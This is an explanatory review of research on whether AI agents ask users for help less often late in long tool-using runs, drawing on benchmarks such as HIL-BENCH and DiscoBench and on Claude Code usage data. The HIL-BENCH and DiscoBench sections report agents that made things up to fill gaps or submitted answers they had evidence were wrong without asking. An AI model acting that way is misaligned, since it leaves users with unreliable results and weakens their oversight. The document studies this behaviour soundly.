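# Whether and why AI agents ask for help less often late in long runs

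## What asking for help means in a long agent run

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools. It reads a file, runs a command or queries a database, then uses the result to choose its next action. A run is one attempt at a task, from the first action to the last, and a step is one action and its result. Runs vary a lot in length. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions with the AI company's coding agent, Claude Code, each user message led to around 10 actions on average and sometimes more than 100.

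During a run, an agent has an information gap when it needs a fact that it can't find or infer because only a person has it. Help-seeking means stopping to ask someone for that fact instead of guessing. It is still unclear whether agents ask less often as a run goes on, and why they would. Few researchers have measured this directly, and much of the evidence comes from related behaviour, such as how agents treat old instructions or earlier plans.

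Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, give a small example of the trouble a missing question can cause. An agent has to write a quarterly report. It spends 30 actions on the wrong table before it emerges that the user meant fiscal quarters, which follow the company's own accounting year, and the agent had used calendar quarters. One question at step two would have prevented the waste. The case is hypothetical but hardly far-fetched. In the same paper they quote a question from GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model of late 2025: "Should I use the FY25 Q1 data or the calendar year Q1?" (FY stands for fiscal year.)

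### The agent loop

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. The harness, the software around the model, supplies the instructions and tools, carries out the tool calls and records the run. Bolin (2026), who works at OpenAI, describes this cycle for the company's coding agent, Codex, in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*.

The harness first assembles a text, which for Codex contains general instructions, tool descriptions, notes on which folders the agent may write to and which one it is working in, and finally the user's request. The context is everything the model reads before it chooses its next action, and engineers measure its length in tokens, which are word pieces. The model then writes either a message to the user, which ends its turn, or a request to call a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the call, appends the call and its output to the context, and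 sends the whole text back to the model, and the cycle repeats.

For the quarterly report, the context starts with the instructions and a request for the Q1 revenue figures. The model calls a tool to list the tables in the sales database. The harness runs the call and adds the list to the context. The model then reads the whole context and calls a tool to describe one table. After 30 rounds, the context holds the instructions, the request, 30 calls, 30 results and any reasoning the harness kept.

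Codex sends the full history with every call, so a doubt from step 2 can affect step 30 only if some trace of it is in the text the model reads at step 30. Each new context begins with an exact copy of the old one and adds new material at the end, so the request and any early doubts stay near the top while the record below them grows. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can handle in one call, and Bolin notes that an agent could exhaust it by making hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. Codex therefore compacts the conversation once it passes a threshold, replacing the history with a shorter list of items that may not include the doubt from step 2.

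### A question is one more action

This loop has no separate step for asking questions. An agent can end its turn with a question, as Bolin points out, but in most of the research it asks through a tool. Gulati and colleagues provided a typical one, called ask_user. It takes a question and optional background, and is described to the agent as useful for ambiguous tasks or missing details. Google's *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* introduces a tool of the same name for the company's coding agent. The equivalent in Claude Code is AskUserQuestion, which according to Anthropic asks the user one to four multiple-choice questions and pauses the run until the user answers, indefinitely if necessary.

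At every step, the agent chooses between ask_user and its other tools, such as those for reading files and running queries. At step 2 of the report, it can ask which quarter the user means or run the next query, and it has the same choice at steps 3 and 20. The ask hazard is the chance that the agent asks at a given step, among runs that have reached that step without a question.

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a set of tasks from which information was deliberately removed, lists three drawbacks of asking for help: it interrupts the person's other work, it halts the run until the reply comes, and too many questions erode the person's trust. It describes an ideal agent as one that asks only when the expected value of information, meaning how much the answer can be expected to improve the result, outweighs these drawbacks.

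Developers can reduce the waiting by marking a tool as asynchronous, which lets the model keep working before the result comes back, as OpenAI's *Async tool calling* describes. OpenAI's prompt guidance for GPT-6.2 suggests using such a tool for questions, so that the agent can work on whatever does not depend on the answer. That would help only a little with the quarterly report, where almost everything depends on the answer. The same guidance recommends that the agent make reasonable, reversible assumptions and state them. This is a sensible compromise between asking and guessing silently, provided that the user reads the assumptions before the agent has built 30 steps on them.

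The effects of permission rules and missing tools are easy to confuse with a reluctance to ask. Claude Code also stops when it needs permission, for example to delete files. Those stops depend on the permission rules in the harness, and a run full of them may contain no request for information. Some agents have no means of asking. Anthropic does not make the AskUserQuestion tool available to subagents, the helpers that a main agent starts for part of the work, and a developer who restricts the list of tools has to remember to include it.

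### What can be missing

Pu and colleagues derived their types of missing information from agents' failures on 33 office tasks in TheAgentCompany, a simulated workplace. Sometimes the goal is unclear, as in "Write the summary", which leaves open the audience and length. Sometimes the agent knows what to produce but lacks a constraint, as in "List top customers", where "top" could refer to revenue or to the number of orders. An input can be missing, as when a user asks for the latest dataset and there are several. The agent may also lack background knowledge that everyone in the office takes for granted, such as which team "the team" is. They call this last type "context", which can be confusing because the word also means the text that a model reads.

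The quarter in the running example falls partly under two types. In their finer list, Pu and colleagues put time periods under constraints and unwritten conventions under background, and a company's habit of counting in fiscal quarters involves both.

An omission is only an information gap if the agent cannot get round it. To rank omissions, Pu and colleagues had a language model score each missing piece for criticality (1 if a wrong value makes the task fail, 0.5 if it spoils part of it, 0 if the difference is cosmetic) and for guessability (0 if someone must tell the agent, 0.5 if it could find out by looking around, 1 if the answer is obvious). They then computed

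priority = criticality × (1 − guessability).

The exact name of an output file, which nobody can guess, gets 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. The name of an input file that the agent could find by listing a folder gets 0.5. Since these scores are only a model's judgment, Pu and colleagues also ran agents on the altered tasks. Of 233 versions of the office tasks with something deleted, 146 failed in every trial, which makes them information gaps in the full sense. In another 54 the outcome varied from trial to trial, so a guess sometimes worked. In 15 the agents reliably worked out what was missing, and the other 18 had become different but valid tasks.

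Some gaps in a request are visible at the start, and others appear only during the work. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on coding and database tasks with three to five gaps each. One database question, for example, asks for a count of "quick pit stops", but no document defines "quick". On the database tasks, questions from Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, covered 63% of the gaps when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the written task and the means to ask. The drop was smallest for contradictions, which are often visible in the task text itself. The researchers designed the gaps to surface through exploration, so 11% is not an estimate for ordinary requests. Still, the result is strong evidence that an agent that asks all its questions before starting can miss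 most of what it needs to know.

If every gap were visible at the start, an agent would be right to ask for help early and then stop asking. Asking less often late in a run is a fault only if new gaps are still appearing.

### Where the agent could have asked

Gulati and colleagues describe the quarterly report only in outline, so the steps below are an illustration. Suppose the company's fiscal year begins in July. Fiscal Q1 then runs from July to September, while calendar Q1 runs from January to March.

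| After step | What the agent has done | What the answer "fiscal" would cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Read the request | No rework, but the files might have settled the matter without a question |
| 2 | Found that the sales table gives both a calendar date and a fiscal period for each sale | No rework |
| 8 | Fetched and cleaned the sales for January to March | Up to 6 steps to redo |
| 18 | Built the revenue table | Up to 16 steps to redo |
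| 26 | Drawn the charts and written the commentary | Up to 24 steps to redo |
| 30 | Opened last year's report and found fiscal quarters in it | Up to 28 steps to redo |

The interruption burdens the user about equally in every row, but the amount of rework increases. Step 2 is the best time to ask because the agent has seen that the files allow both readings but has not yet acted on either. If it never asks and never opens last year's report, it delivers a tidy document about the wrong three months, and the user has to deal with the consequences.

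The figures in the last column are worst cases, since some work, such as the code that draws a chart, can be reused with different numbers. Gulati and colleagues estimated the real loss by supplying the missing fact at fixed points in a run and counting the earlier actions that did not occur in runs with full information. On tasks from TheAgentCompany, the share of such actions was zero when the fact came 10% of the way through and 21.7% when it came at 90%. On MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of shorter tasks that call many different tools, the share rose from 38.4% to 52.9%. They treat these numbers as upper bounds because some of the exploration they counted as wasted taught the agent something useful. The quarterly report, with 28 of its 30 steps at risk, is a severe case.

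A second gap appears at step 14, when the agent is building the revenue table and finds sales in euros. The files don't show which day's exchange rate the company uses. The agent could not have asked about this at step 2 because it had not yet seen the euro sales.

### Steps, context length and progress

Three quantities grow as the agent works on the report. The step count is the number of actions it has taken. Context length is the number of tokens the model has to read before its next action. Progress is how much of the task is done, and researchers need an external measure of it. Pu and colleagues use checkpoints, which are intermediate goals in office tasks and tests that the finished code has to pass in code repairs.

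Step count, context length and progress can change separately. Reading one long contract adds thousands of tokens in a single step. Five failed attempts to open a locked file add steps and text but no progress, and compaction shortens the context without undoing any work. Progress is the hardest to define, because an agent at step 30 can have a nearly finished report but almost none of the report the user wanted. If agents do ask for help less often late in a run, the decline might follow any of these quantities, and a chart of questions against step number can't show which.

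Such a chart would not explain the decline either. One proposed cause is dilution. The doubt about the quarter is clear at step 2 but loses influence as query results pile up after it. Another is plan commitment, in which the agent sticks with January–March because it has already chosen those months, even when it finds reasons to reconsider. The third is self-imitation, a model's tendency to repeat the kinds of action already in its record. After 20 queries and no questions, the most likely next step is another query.

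### Why late questions matter for oversight

People cannot approve every step of a long run, and in practice they don't try. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that people were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. New Claude Code users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. These figures cover one company's products in late 2025 and early 2026, and they rest partly on classifications by Anthropic's own model. Still, the direction is what one would expect, since approval gets more tedious with every step.

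A user who no longer approves steps can still interrupt the agent, but only after noticing that something is wrong. Otherwise the agent has to stop by itself, so Anthropic counts these stops as an important kind of oversight. It found that Claude Code stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Another 13% were to clarify a vague request.

Users are also more likely to miss choices the agent makes late in a run. In its study of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) and only about 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). The choice of exchange rate at step 14 looks like an execution detail, but it changes the revenue figure just as the choice of quarter does. A user who answers the question about quarters at step 2 and then goes to a meeting has no say in the exchange rate unless the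 agent asks again. Because the report will cover the right months, the user will have little reason to check the rest.

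## When in a run agents ask

A single run shows very little about whether agents ask less often as they go on. Suppose the agent that writes the quarterly report asks about the quarter at step 2 and never mentions the exchange rate it needs at step 14. It may have overlooked that some figures are in euros, or it may have found a usable rate in a footnote. Counting questions over hundreds of runs isn't enough either, because fewer runs reach each later step, and those that do differ from those that ended earlier.

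The ask hazard corrects for the shrinking number of runs. Statisticians who study lifespans use the same idea. Few people die at the age of 100, because few people get that far, yet a person of 100 is much more likely to die within the year than a person of 70. So statisticians divide the deaths at each age by the number of people who reached it. For agents, the sum is

ask hazard at step *t* = runs that ask their first question at step *t* ÷ runs that reach step *t* without having asked

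Suppose the agents in 100 long runs have a constant hazard of 10%, meaning that an agent that hasn't yet asked a question has a 10% chance of asking one at each step. Ten agents would ask at step 1, nine of the remaining 90 at step 2, about eight at step 3 and about four at step 10. A bar chart of first questions by step would slope downward throughout, even though an agent that hasn't asked before step 10 is as likely to ask then as it was at step 1.

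The hazard covers only the first question in a run. To learn whether the agent would later ask about the exchange rate, someone would have to restart the count after the question about the quarter.

### What would count as a decline

Before an agent can ask a useful question, a gap has to be open. The agent then has to notice the gap, and it has to ask instead of guessing. Among runs that have reached a step without asking,

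ask hazard = P(a gap is open) × P(the agent notices it, if it is open) × P(the agent asks, if it has noticed)

How often runs have an open gap, how often the agent notices it, and how often it then asks can each change while the other two stay the same. In an invented example, 60 of 100 runs have an open gap early on. The agent notices the gap in half of those runs (30) and asks in 60% of the runs where it notices (18). Later, it asks in only 6 of 100 runs, which could happen in several ways.

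| Invented example, per 100 runs | Gap open | Agent notices | Agent asks | Open gaps that lead to a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 60 | 30 | 18 | 30% |
| Late, if most gaps have closed | 20 | 10 | 6 | 30% |
| Late, if the agent notices less | 60 | 10 | 6 | 10% |
| Late, if the agent notices as much but asks less | 60 | 30 | 6 | 10% |

A chart of questions would show the same fall, from 18 to 6, in all three late cases. But if most gaps have closed because the agent has read the files or the user has supplied the details in passing, the agent has less to ask about and hasn't itself changed. A fall in the share of open gaps that lead to a question should worry a user.

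Of the proposed causes, dilution should mainly make agents notice fewer gaps, while plan commitment and self-imitation should mostly make them ask less about the gaps they do notice. An agent committed to its plan may notice that the sales table allows two readings and still carry on with the one it chose. An agent can also have a good reason to ask less late in a run, if the answers would by then improve the result very little.

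The formula leaves out questions that aren't about missing information. Agents ask a fair number of these, so a raw count of questions can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to gaps in information.

### Which runs are left

The hazard can fall even if no gap closes and the agent never changes. In a second invented example, each of 100 runs consists of equal stages. In 50 runs the hazard is 0.5 at every stage, perhaps because the request was vague, and in the other 50 it is 0.1. At the first stage 25 + 5 = 30 runs ask, so the pooled hazard is 30%. That leaves 25 runs with vague requests and 45 with clear ones. On average, 12.5 + 4.5 = 17 of these 70 ask at the second stage (24%), and 10.3 of the remaining 53 ask at the third (19%). The hazard within each run stays the same, but runs with vague requests fall from half of those counted at the first stage to less than a quarter at the third,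 because most have already asked and are no longer counted. With more stages, the pooled hazard would fall towards 10%.

Real data contain mixtures of this kind. Gulati and colleagues, for instance, found that data-analysis tasks drew more questions than simple administrative ones. Pooling the two should make the hazard of asking fall over time, even if the agent's behavior doesn't change during a run.

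Selection can also hide a decline in asking. Simple tasks finish quickly, so runs that reach step 100 are mostly attempts at hard tasks, which may contain more gaps. An agent that becomes steadily less willing to ask could then have a flat or even rising pooled hazard.

A similar problem arises in DiscoBench, a set of 211 search questions with 463 built-in ambiguities, which Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe in *When Search Agents Should Ask*. Each question is an ordered chain of checkpoints, and an agent must answer one correctly to reach the next. Tao and colleagues score ambiguity detection only at the checkpoints an agent reaches. Scores at late checkpoints therefore come only from runs that have gone well so far, and a high detection rate there would be weak evidence of what agents do late in an average run. To compare how agents behave, they used only the 146 ambiguous checkpoints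 that all nine models in the comparison had reached. This allows a fair comparison between models, but not between early and late checkpoints.

Giving one model the same task many times is the cleanest way to remove differences between tasks and between models, though the runs can still diverge after the first few steps.

### Where the first question falls

The most direct evidence on timing comes from 300 sessions that Gulati and colleagues ran separately from the experiment in which they supplied answers at fixed points. Three models each completed 100 sessions on seven tasks from TheAgentCompany, with some information missing, and could use the ask_user tool at any point to get that information from a simulated user. The prompt encouraged asking by telling the agents that an automatic grader would look for exact answers, that the task might lack critical information, and that they should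 use ask_user to get it.

| Model | Sessions with a question | Questions in all | Mean position of first question | Median position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52 of 100 | 89 | 43% of the run | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23 of 100 | 23 | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 of 100 | 0 | none | none |

Of all first questions, 72% came between 25% and 50% of the way through the run. First questions therefore peaked somewhere before the middle, whereas most would have come at the start if agents asked less and less from the first step onwards.

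The hazard of a first question was highest in the second quarter of the run. Of the 75 first questions, 72%, or 54, came in that quarter. With 300 sessions in total, that is a hazard of at least 18%. If the other 21 first questions all came in the first quarter, the hazard there would be 7%. If they all came after the halfway mark, it would be under 9% for that entire half.

After that peak it dropped, as it would if agents became less willing to ask late in a run. The example with two groups of runs also produces a drop. By the halfway mark, the sessions most likely to produce a question had already done so. Those still in the count included all 100 from Gemini 3 Flash, which never asked, and the sessions of the other two models that were never going to lead to a question. These data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

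Another difficulty affects the peak itself. Gulati and colleagues give each question's position as a share of the run's total length, so a question at step 4 counts as 50% if the run ends at step 8 and as 10% if it ends at step 40. The answer affects how long the run continues, so a question's position depends partly on what happens after it. A hazard should depend only on what has happened up to the moment of asking.

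The medians are also suspicious. Both are 50%, and only 21 of the 75 first questions fall outside the band from 25% to 50%, so many must be at or very close to the halfway mark. That would be an odd coincidence in long runs, but it happens automatically when an agent takes only two actions, asking a question and then giving its final answer. These tasks take 6 to 49 actions when nothing is missing, but GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 3% of its sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 11%, so some agents may have given up early. Gulati and colleagues don't publish step counts for the sessions, so a question asked halfway through could have come at step 1 or step 20.

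The effective sample is also smaller than 300 sessions. There were only seven tasks, and the models ran at the setting that makes their output most repeatable, so many of the sessions are probably near-copies of one another. The figures are still useful because the agents chose when to ask, but they support conclusions only about a few office tasks and three models from 2025.

Other experiments do support the low rate of asking at the very start. In DiscoBench, Tao and colleagues found that each of the nine models asked before running any search at only 0 to 7 of the 146 shared checkpoints. The models searched first and then asked at 23% to 55% of checkpoints, depending on the model. One of the questions concerns a game by Pathea Games that "won an award". Two of its games did, and an agent that doesn't already know this has no reason to ask until a search turns up both.

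The same holds for the database tasks in HIL-BENCH, where Elfeki and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 missed most gaps unless it could explore. A sensible agent should therefore be unlikely to ask at first, more likely once it has explored, and less likely again as the gaps close. The 300 sessions fit that pattern about as well as they fit a failure to ask late in the run.

Newer models hardly ask at all in some settings. In *EGOUSEBENCH*, Chen, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested agents that use websites on behalf of someone wearing a camera. The agent sees video from the wearer's point of view and has up to 20 steps to complete a task, such as putting a product in a cart or saving a tutorial. In 28 of the tasks, the request fits more than one thing in view, and a single question would clear it up. Six models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, both from autumn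 2026, attempted each task in two versions, one with the full recording available before they started and one with the video arriving as they worked.

The agent asked a question in 7 of the 336 runs, each time before it first selected an item. Seven questions are too few to show that the agent stops asking once it has committed to a choice. More importantly, the hazard of asking is close to zero at every step. It has almost no room to fall, so a benchmark like this one could not detect a late decline even if there were one.

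### Noticing a gap and asking about it

When an agent doesn't ask for help, it may have missed the gap or noticed it and gone ahead anyway. Elfeki and colleagues come closest to separating the two, because their design fixes the share of runs with an open gap. Trained annotators hid or blurred several facts in each of 150 coding tasks and 150 database tasks that strong models can usually solve, for a total of 1,131 facts. About 42% of the gaps are missing values, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions, such as a request for statistics about northern California schools that names southern ones.

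The benchmark included a gap only if the answer was nowhere in the files and too hard to guess, so the gap stays open until the agent asks. Common defaults such as three retries didn't qualify, because an experienced programmer would guess them. Elfeki and colleagues then checked that the tested models passed each task at most 5% of the time when they couldn't ask, and that at least one model passed close to 90% of the time when every gap was filled in.

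The agent asks through a tool called ask_human. Another language model compares the question with the list of gaps and returns the hidden fact if the question targets one of them. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". A question that touches on two gaps gets only one answer. In a check against human judgments, this model was right 97% of the time when it accepted a question, and it accepted 91% of the questions it should have.

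Recall is the share of gaps that the agent resolved by asking, and precision is the share of its questions that addressed a gap. The score is their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. For example, if an agent asks 50 questions and four of them each resolve one of five gaps, its recall is 80%, its precision is 8%, and its score is 14.5%.

| Model | Database tasks: recall | Precision | Questions per task | Coding tasks: recall | Precision | Questions per task |
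|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 15% | 25% | 1.0 | 26% | 69% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 23% | 38% | 1.7 | 31% | 61% | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60% | 47% | 6.6 | 38% | 57% | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% | 62% | 4.5 | 36% | 28% | 4.7 |

Tasks had nearly four gaps on average. Even the best models missed more than a third of them, and on coding tasks every model missed more than 60%. A single unfilled gap fails a task, so pass rates fell too. With three attempts per task and one success counted as a pass, the models passed 86% to 91% of the database tasks when they had full information. When they had to ask for it, the highest pass rate was 38% on database tasks and 12% on coding tasks. Elfeki and colleagues suspect that agents guess more on coding tasks because they know so many common ways of doing things, one of which always looks reasonable.

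The precision column matters for interpreting the ask hazard. On coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked the most questions of any model, but nearly three quarters of them matched none of the listed gaps. Recording only the timing of its questions would therefore mostly measure questions unrelated to the planted gaps. Some of those questions may have been reasonable ones the annotators hadn't anticipated, but they would still make any trend harder to see.

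Recall depends on both noticing a gap and asking about it, so an agent with a recall of 15% might overlook most gaps, or notice them and guess. To tell these apart, Elfeki and colleagues had a language model classify more than 3,600 records of failed runs. The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs, with little sign that they had noticed anything missing, and giving them the ability to ask barely changed how they failed. These results suggest that the GPT models failed to notice the gaps.

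By contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway in 9 of its 20 alignment failures on database runs (45%). The researchers use "alignment failure" for runs in which the agent pursued the wrong goal or made something up to fill a gap. The agent had no tool for asking a person in the database runs, so the result isn't clear evidence that it noticed a problem and chose not to ask.

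In runs where agents had a tool for asking, they submitted despite clear evidence that their answer was wrong in 37 of 110 alignment failures (8 of 20 for one model and 29 of 90 for the other three combined). Submission is about the latest point in a run at which an agent could ask, so these cases bear more closely on late failures to ask than anything else in the study. They are still weak evidence, because the agent may already have asked and received "irrelevant question", or may have known that something was wrong without knowing that a person could fix it.

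In DiscoBench, Tao and colleagues found a comparable group of agents that searched more than three times at a checkpoint and then answered without asking. This happened at 16% of the shared checkpoints for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 53% for Tencent's Hunyuan 3.0 Preview. Agents that did this answered correctly 52% of the time on average, compared with 57% for those that guessed after three or fewer searches and 93% for those that searched and then asked.

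Tao and colleagues conclude that the heavy searchers had often noticed several candidates and doubted which was right, but did not ask. They may be right, but they infer this awareness from the number of searches. Agents also search longer when a checkpoint is difficult and the results are thin, and that alone could explain why the heavy searchers did slightly worse than the quick guessers. The 93% is less surprising given that the agents that asked received a clue. The comparison does show that agents that don't ask behave in at least two ways, guessing quickly or searching many times first, and that the second is common.

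Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max asked only 0.07 questions per DiscoBench question, although each DiscoBench question contained about two ambiguities on average. When it did ask, it asked the right thing at 95% of checkpoints. It evidently knows how to ask a good question, but either doesn't notice when one is needed or notices and doesn't ask.

Success rates can hide all of this. Chen and colleagues reviewed 78 successful runs on their ambiguous tasks. In only 3 had the agent asked and received an answer before making its choice. In 69, the request still had more than one plausible reading when the agent chose, and it guessed right through luck or good instincts. Those runs got full credit, so an agent that learns from results like these has little reason to ask. A user would also be just as pleased with them, until a guess went wrong.

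### Totals per run

No study found so far reports how likely agents are to ask for help at each step of a run. Researchers mostly report how often agents ask over a whole run. Pu and colleagues, for example, give the share of runs with a question and the average number of questions in those runs. From these figures they conclude that GPT-5.2 asks too much and the Gemini models too little, but the figures don't show when in a run the agents asked.

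Total counts of questions are hard to convert into a trend over a run, as the largest set of real sessions illustrates. Anthropic compared about 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by the complexity of the user's goal. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its rate of questions rose faster with complexity than the rate of user interruptions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but adds that Claude may still stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

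Agents could ask twice as many questions on complex tasks as on simple ones and still become much less likely to ask as each run goes on. Complex tasks usually take longer, and longer runs have more steps at which an agent could ask. If, for illustration, an agent had a 1% chance of asking at every step, a 10-step run would have a 10% chance of containing a question and a 25-step run a 22% chance. If the chance per step halved after step 10, a 33-step run would still be twice as likely as a 10-step run to contain a question.

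Run length also doesn't fully explain how often agents ask. Chen and colleagues tested 93 composite tasks, which combine several kinds of change in one run. Gemini 3.8 Flash obtained an answer from the user in 26 of the 68 with ambiguous requests (38%), compared with 1 of 28 simpler ambiguous tasks under the same live video. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did so in 9 of 68, up from none of 28. Gemini's runs were longer on the composite tasks, at roughly 15 steps instead of 10. If its chance of obtaining an answer were the same at every step, the extra steps would raise its rate only from about 4% to about 5%. Something else about the composite tasks made the agent ask, but they differ from the simpler ones in several ways at once, so we can't tell what it was.

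The product around the model can also create a trend in when agents ask. Anthropic notes that Claude Code's Plan Mode may affect how often it asks. In this mode the agent works out a plan with the user before it changes anything, so questions cluster at the beginning, and a decline after planning would come from the product's design. Timing may also depend on why the agent stops. In Anthropic's data, 12% of Claude's stops were to request missing passwords or other access, and 21% were to gather diagnostic information or test results. One would expect the agent to need a password when it first tries to log in and test results once there is something to test, so a single curve for all stops would combine different patterns.

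Users also provide information the agent lacks before it asks. The most common reason people interrupted Claude Code was to supply missing technical context or correct something, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Experienced users interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so the runs they supervise may contain few late questions because they have already given the agent what it would have asked for.

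Anthropic may already have most of the data needed to measure when agents ask for help. It records how long Claude Code works in each turn before it finishes, asks something or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasts around 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. That growth alone could mean that agents ask less, that they take on bigger jobs, or that users leave them alone for longer. But Anthropic has also classified the reasons for stopping in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. Sorting turn lengths by how the turns ended would give the ask hazard (the chance that an agent still working stops to ask) for each minute of work on real tasks. It would not show which sessions still had an open gap. Finding that out would require reading the sessions or planting gaps on purpose.

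## Whether a late question is still worth asking

An agent may be right to ask less often late in a run. A late answer usually changes less of the work than an early one, but the question disrupts the user about as much. Asking less often is a fault only if the answers the agent misses would still have been worth the interruption.

In decision theory, the value of information is the expected result if the agent chooses after hearing the answer, minus the expected result if it chooses without it. Suppose a quarterly report on the right three months is worth 100 points and a report on the wrong ones is worth nothing. Before it starts, the agent thinks the user is equally likely to want fiscal or calendar quarters. It can expect 50 points if it guesses and 100 if it asks, so the answer is worth 50 points. The agent should ask if the burden of the interruption on the user is less than that.

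### How finished work lowers the value

Gulati and colleagues propose a limit on what a late answer can be worth. They define commitment, C(t), as the share of the steps taken so far that depend on the missing item. If VOI(t) is the value of an answer that arrives at step *t*, then

VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − C(t))

They reason that the agent can't undo the steps it has already committed, so only the rest of the value is recoverable.

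In the quarterly report, the first two steps (reading the request and finding the sales table) are the same for either kind of quarter, and every later step depends on which kind is chosen. The last column of this table drops the assumption that work is permanent and assumes instead that the agent can redo any step for a one-point penalty.

| After step | Steps that depend on the quarter | C(t) | Most the answer can be worth under the bound | Worth if the agent can redo the work |
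|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0% | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 0 of 2 | 0% | 50 | 50 |
| 8 | 6 of 8 | 75% | 12.5 | 47 |
| 18 | 16 of 18 | 89% | 5.6 | 42 |
| 26 | 24 of 26 | 92% | 3.8 | 38 |

At step 18, for example, the answer has a 50% chance of being "fiscal". If it is, the agent loses 16 points by redoing its work but still delivers a report worth 100, so the answer is worth 0.5 × (100 − 16) = 42 points. If the user loses 5 points for each question, the agent should stop asking soon after step 18 under the bound, but be willing to ask throughout the run if it can redo its work.

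I expect most office and coding work to be closer to the last column, since an agent can redo work such as building a spreadsheet. For work like this, the inequality doesn't hold, and a late question is still worth asking until just before the first step that nobody can reverse, such as emailing a report to the board.

The value of asking also depends on what the agent has learned in the meantime. At step 30 it opens last year's report and finds fiscal quarters in it. Suppose it now thinks fiscal is 90% likely. Without an answer, its best choice is to redo 28 steps. Asking first helps only if calendar quarters were right, a 10% chance, but it then saves 28 points of needless work and a report worth 100 points. The question is therefore worth 0.1 × 128 = 12.8 points, which is much less than at the start but still more than the points lost to the interruption.

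Commitment has to be counted separately for each gap. When the agent finds sales in euros at step 14, the run is nearly half over, but no step so far depends on the exchange rate, so C(14) for that gap is zero and the answer has its full value. The bound therefore gives an agent a reason to stop asking about old gaps, but not about new ones.

### Supplying the answer at fixed points

Gulati and colleagues expected the value of an answer to fall at different speeds depending on what information was missing. A missing goal affects almost every step, so the value of clarifying it should collapse early. An agent can often find a missing input by exploring, so the value of asking for it should fall more gradually. A constraint that arrives late might conflict with finished work and disrupt it.

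To test this, they controlled when the agent received missing information instead of letting it decide whether to ask. They used 84 tasks from the set that Pu and colleagues built, each with a fact missing from the request: 36 from MCP-Atlas, 30 from TheAgentCompany and 18 from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of code repairs. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash attempted all of them, and DeepSeek V3.2 attempted only the MCP-Atlas tasks. Newer models have since replaced all four. Each model attempted each of its tasks three times under seven conditions, for 6,048 runs in total. In one condition it had the complete request, and in another it never got the missing fact. In the other five, it received the fact 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through the run.

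Each insertion point was a percentage of the average length of the model's three runs with full information. If those runs averaged 20 steps, the 50% point was step 10. At the chosen point, the harness inserted a message that looked as if the user had just remembered something, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The agent had no tool for asking questions.

The table gives the share of task–model pairs in which at least one of the three attempts succeeded.

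| Benchmark | Missing item | Pairs | Full information | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | Goal | 18 | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| | Input | 28 | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| | Constraint | 23 | 12% | 17% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 12% |
| | Background | 5 | 80% | 80% | 60% | 60% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| TheAgentCompany | Goal | 65 | 20% | 11% | 8% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 12% |
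| | Input | 50 | 29% | 23% | 21% | 25% | 21% | 21% | 19% |
| | Constraint | 15 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Goal | 21 | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| | Input | 24 | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| | Constraint | 31 | 81% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 56% |
| | Background | 12 | 67% | 92% | 92% | 67% | 92% | 92% | 75% |

The clearest result is in the first row: on MCP-Atlas, an answer about the goal was worth almost as much at 10% as a complete request, lost most of its value by 30%, and was worth nothing by 70%. In one task the user wanted a file for a spreadsheet, but without further detail the models produced JSON, a format meant for programs. When a message specifying CSV arrived at 10%, the agent wrote CSV from the start. At 50%, two of the three models whose runs Gulati and colleagues describe had to throw away three to five steps,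 and at 90% all three had already finished the task in the wrong format.

Answers to questions about inputs lost value more slowly, as predicted. An agent that doesn't know which table holds the customer records can list the tables and look. The MCP-Atlas results for missing constraints can't be used to judge timing, because the models did no better with the full request than with the constraint left out.

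On SWE-Bench Pro, late answers kept much of their value. The models passed 83% of the time with the complete request, but 46% when the goal was missing and they got no answer. An answer 90% of the way through the run raised the pass rate by 25 points, to 71%, which was about two thirds of the possible gain. This may be because code is easy to revise.

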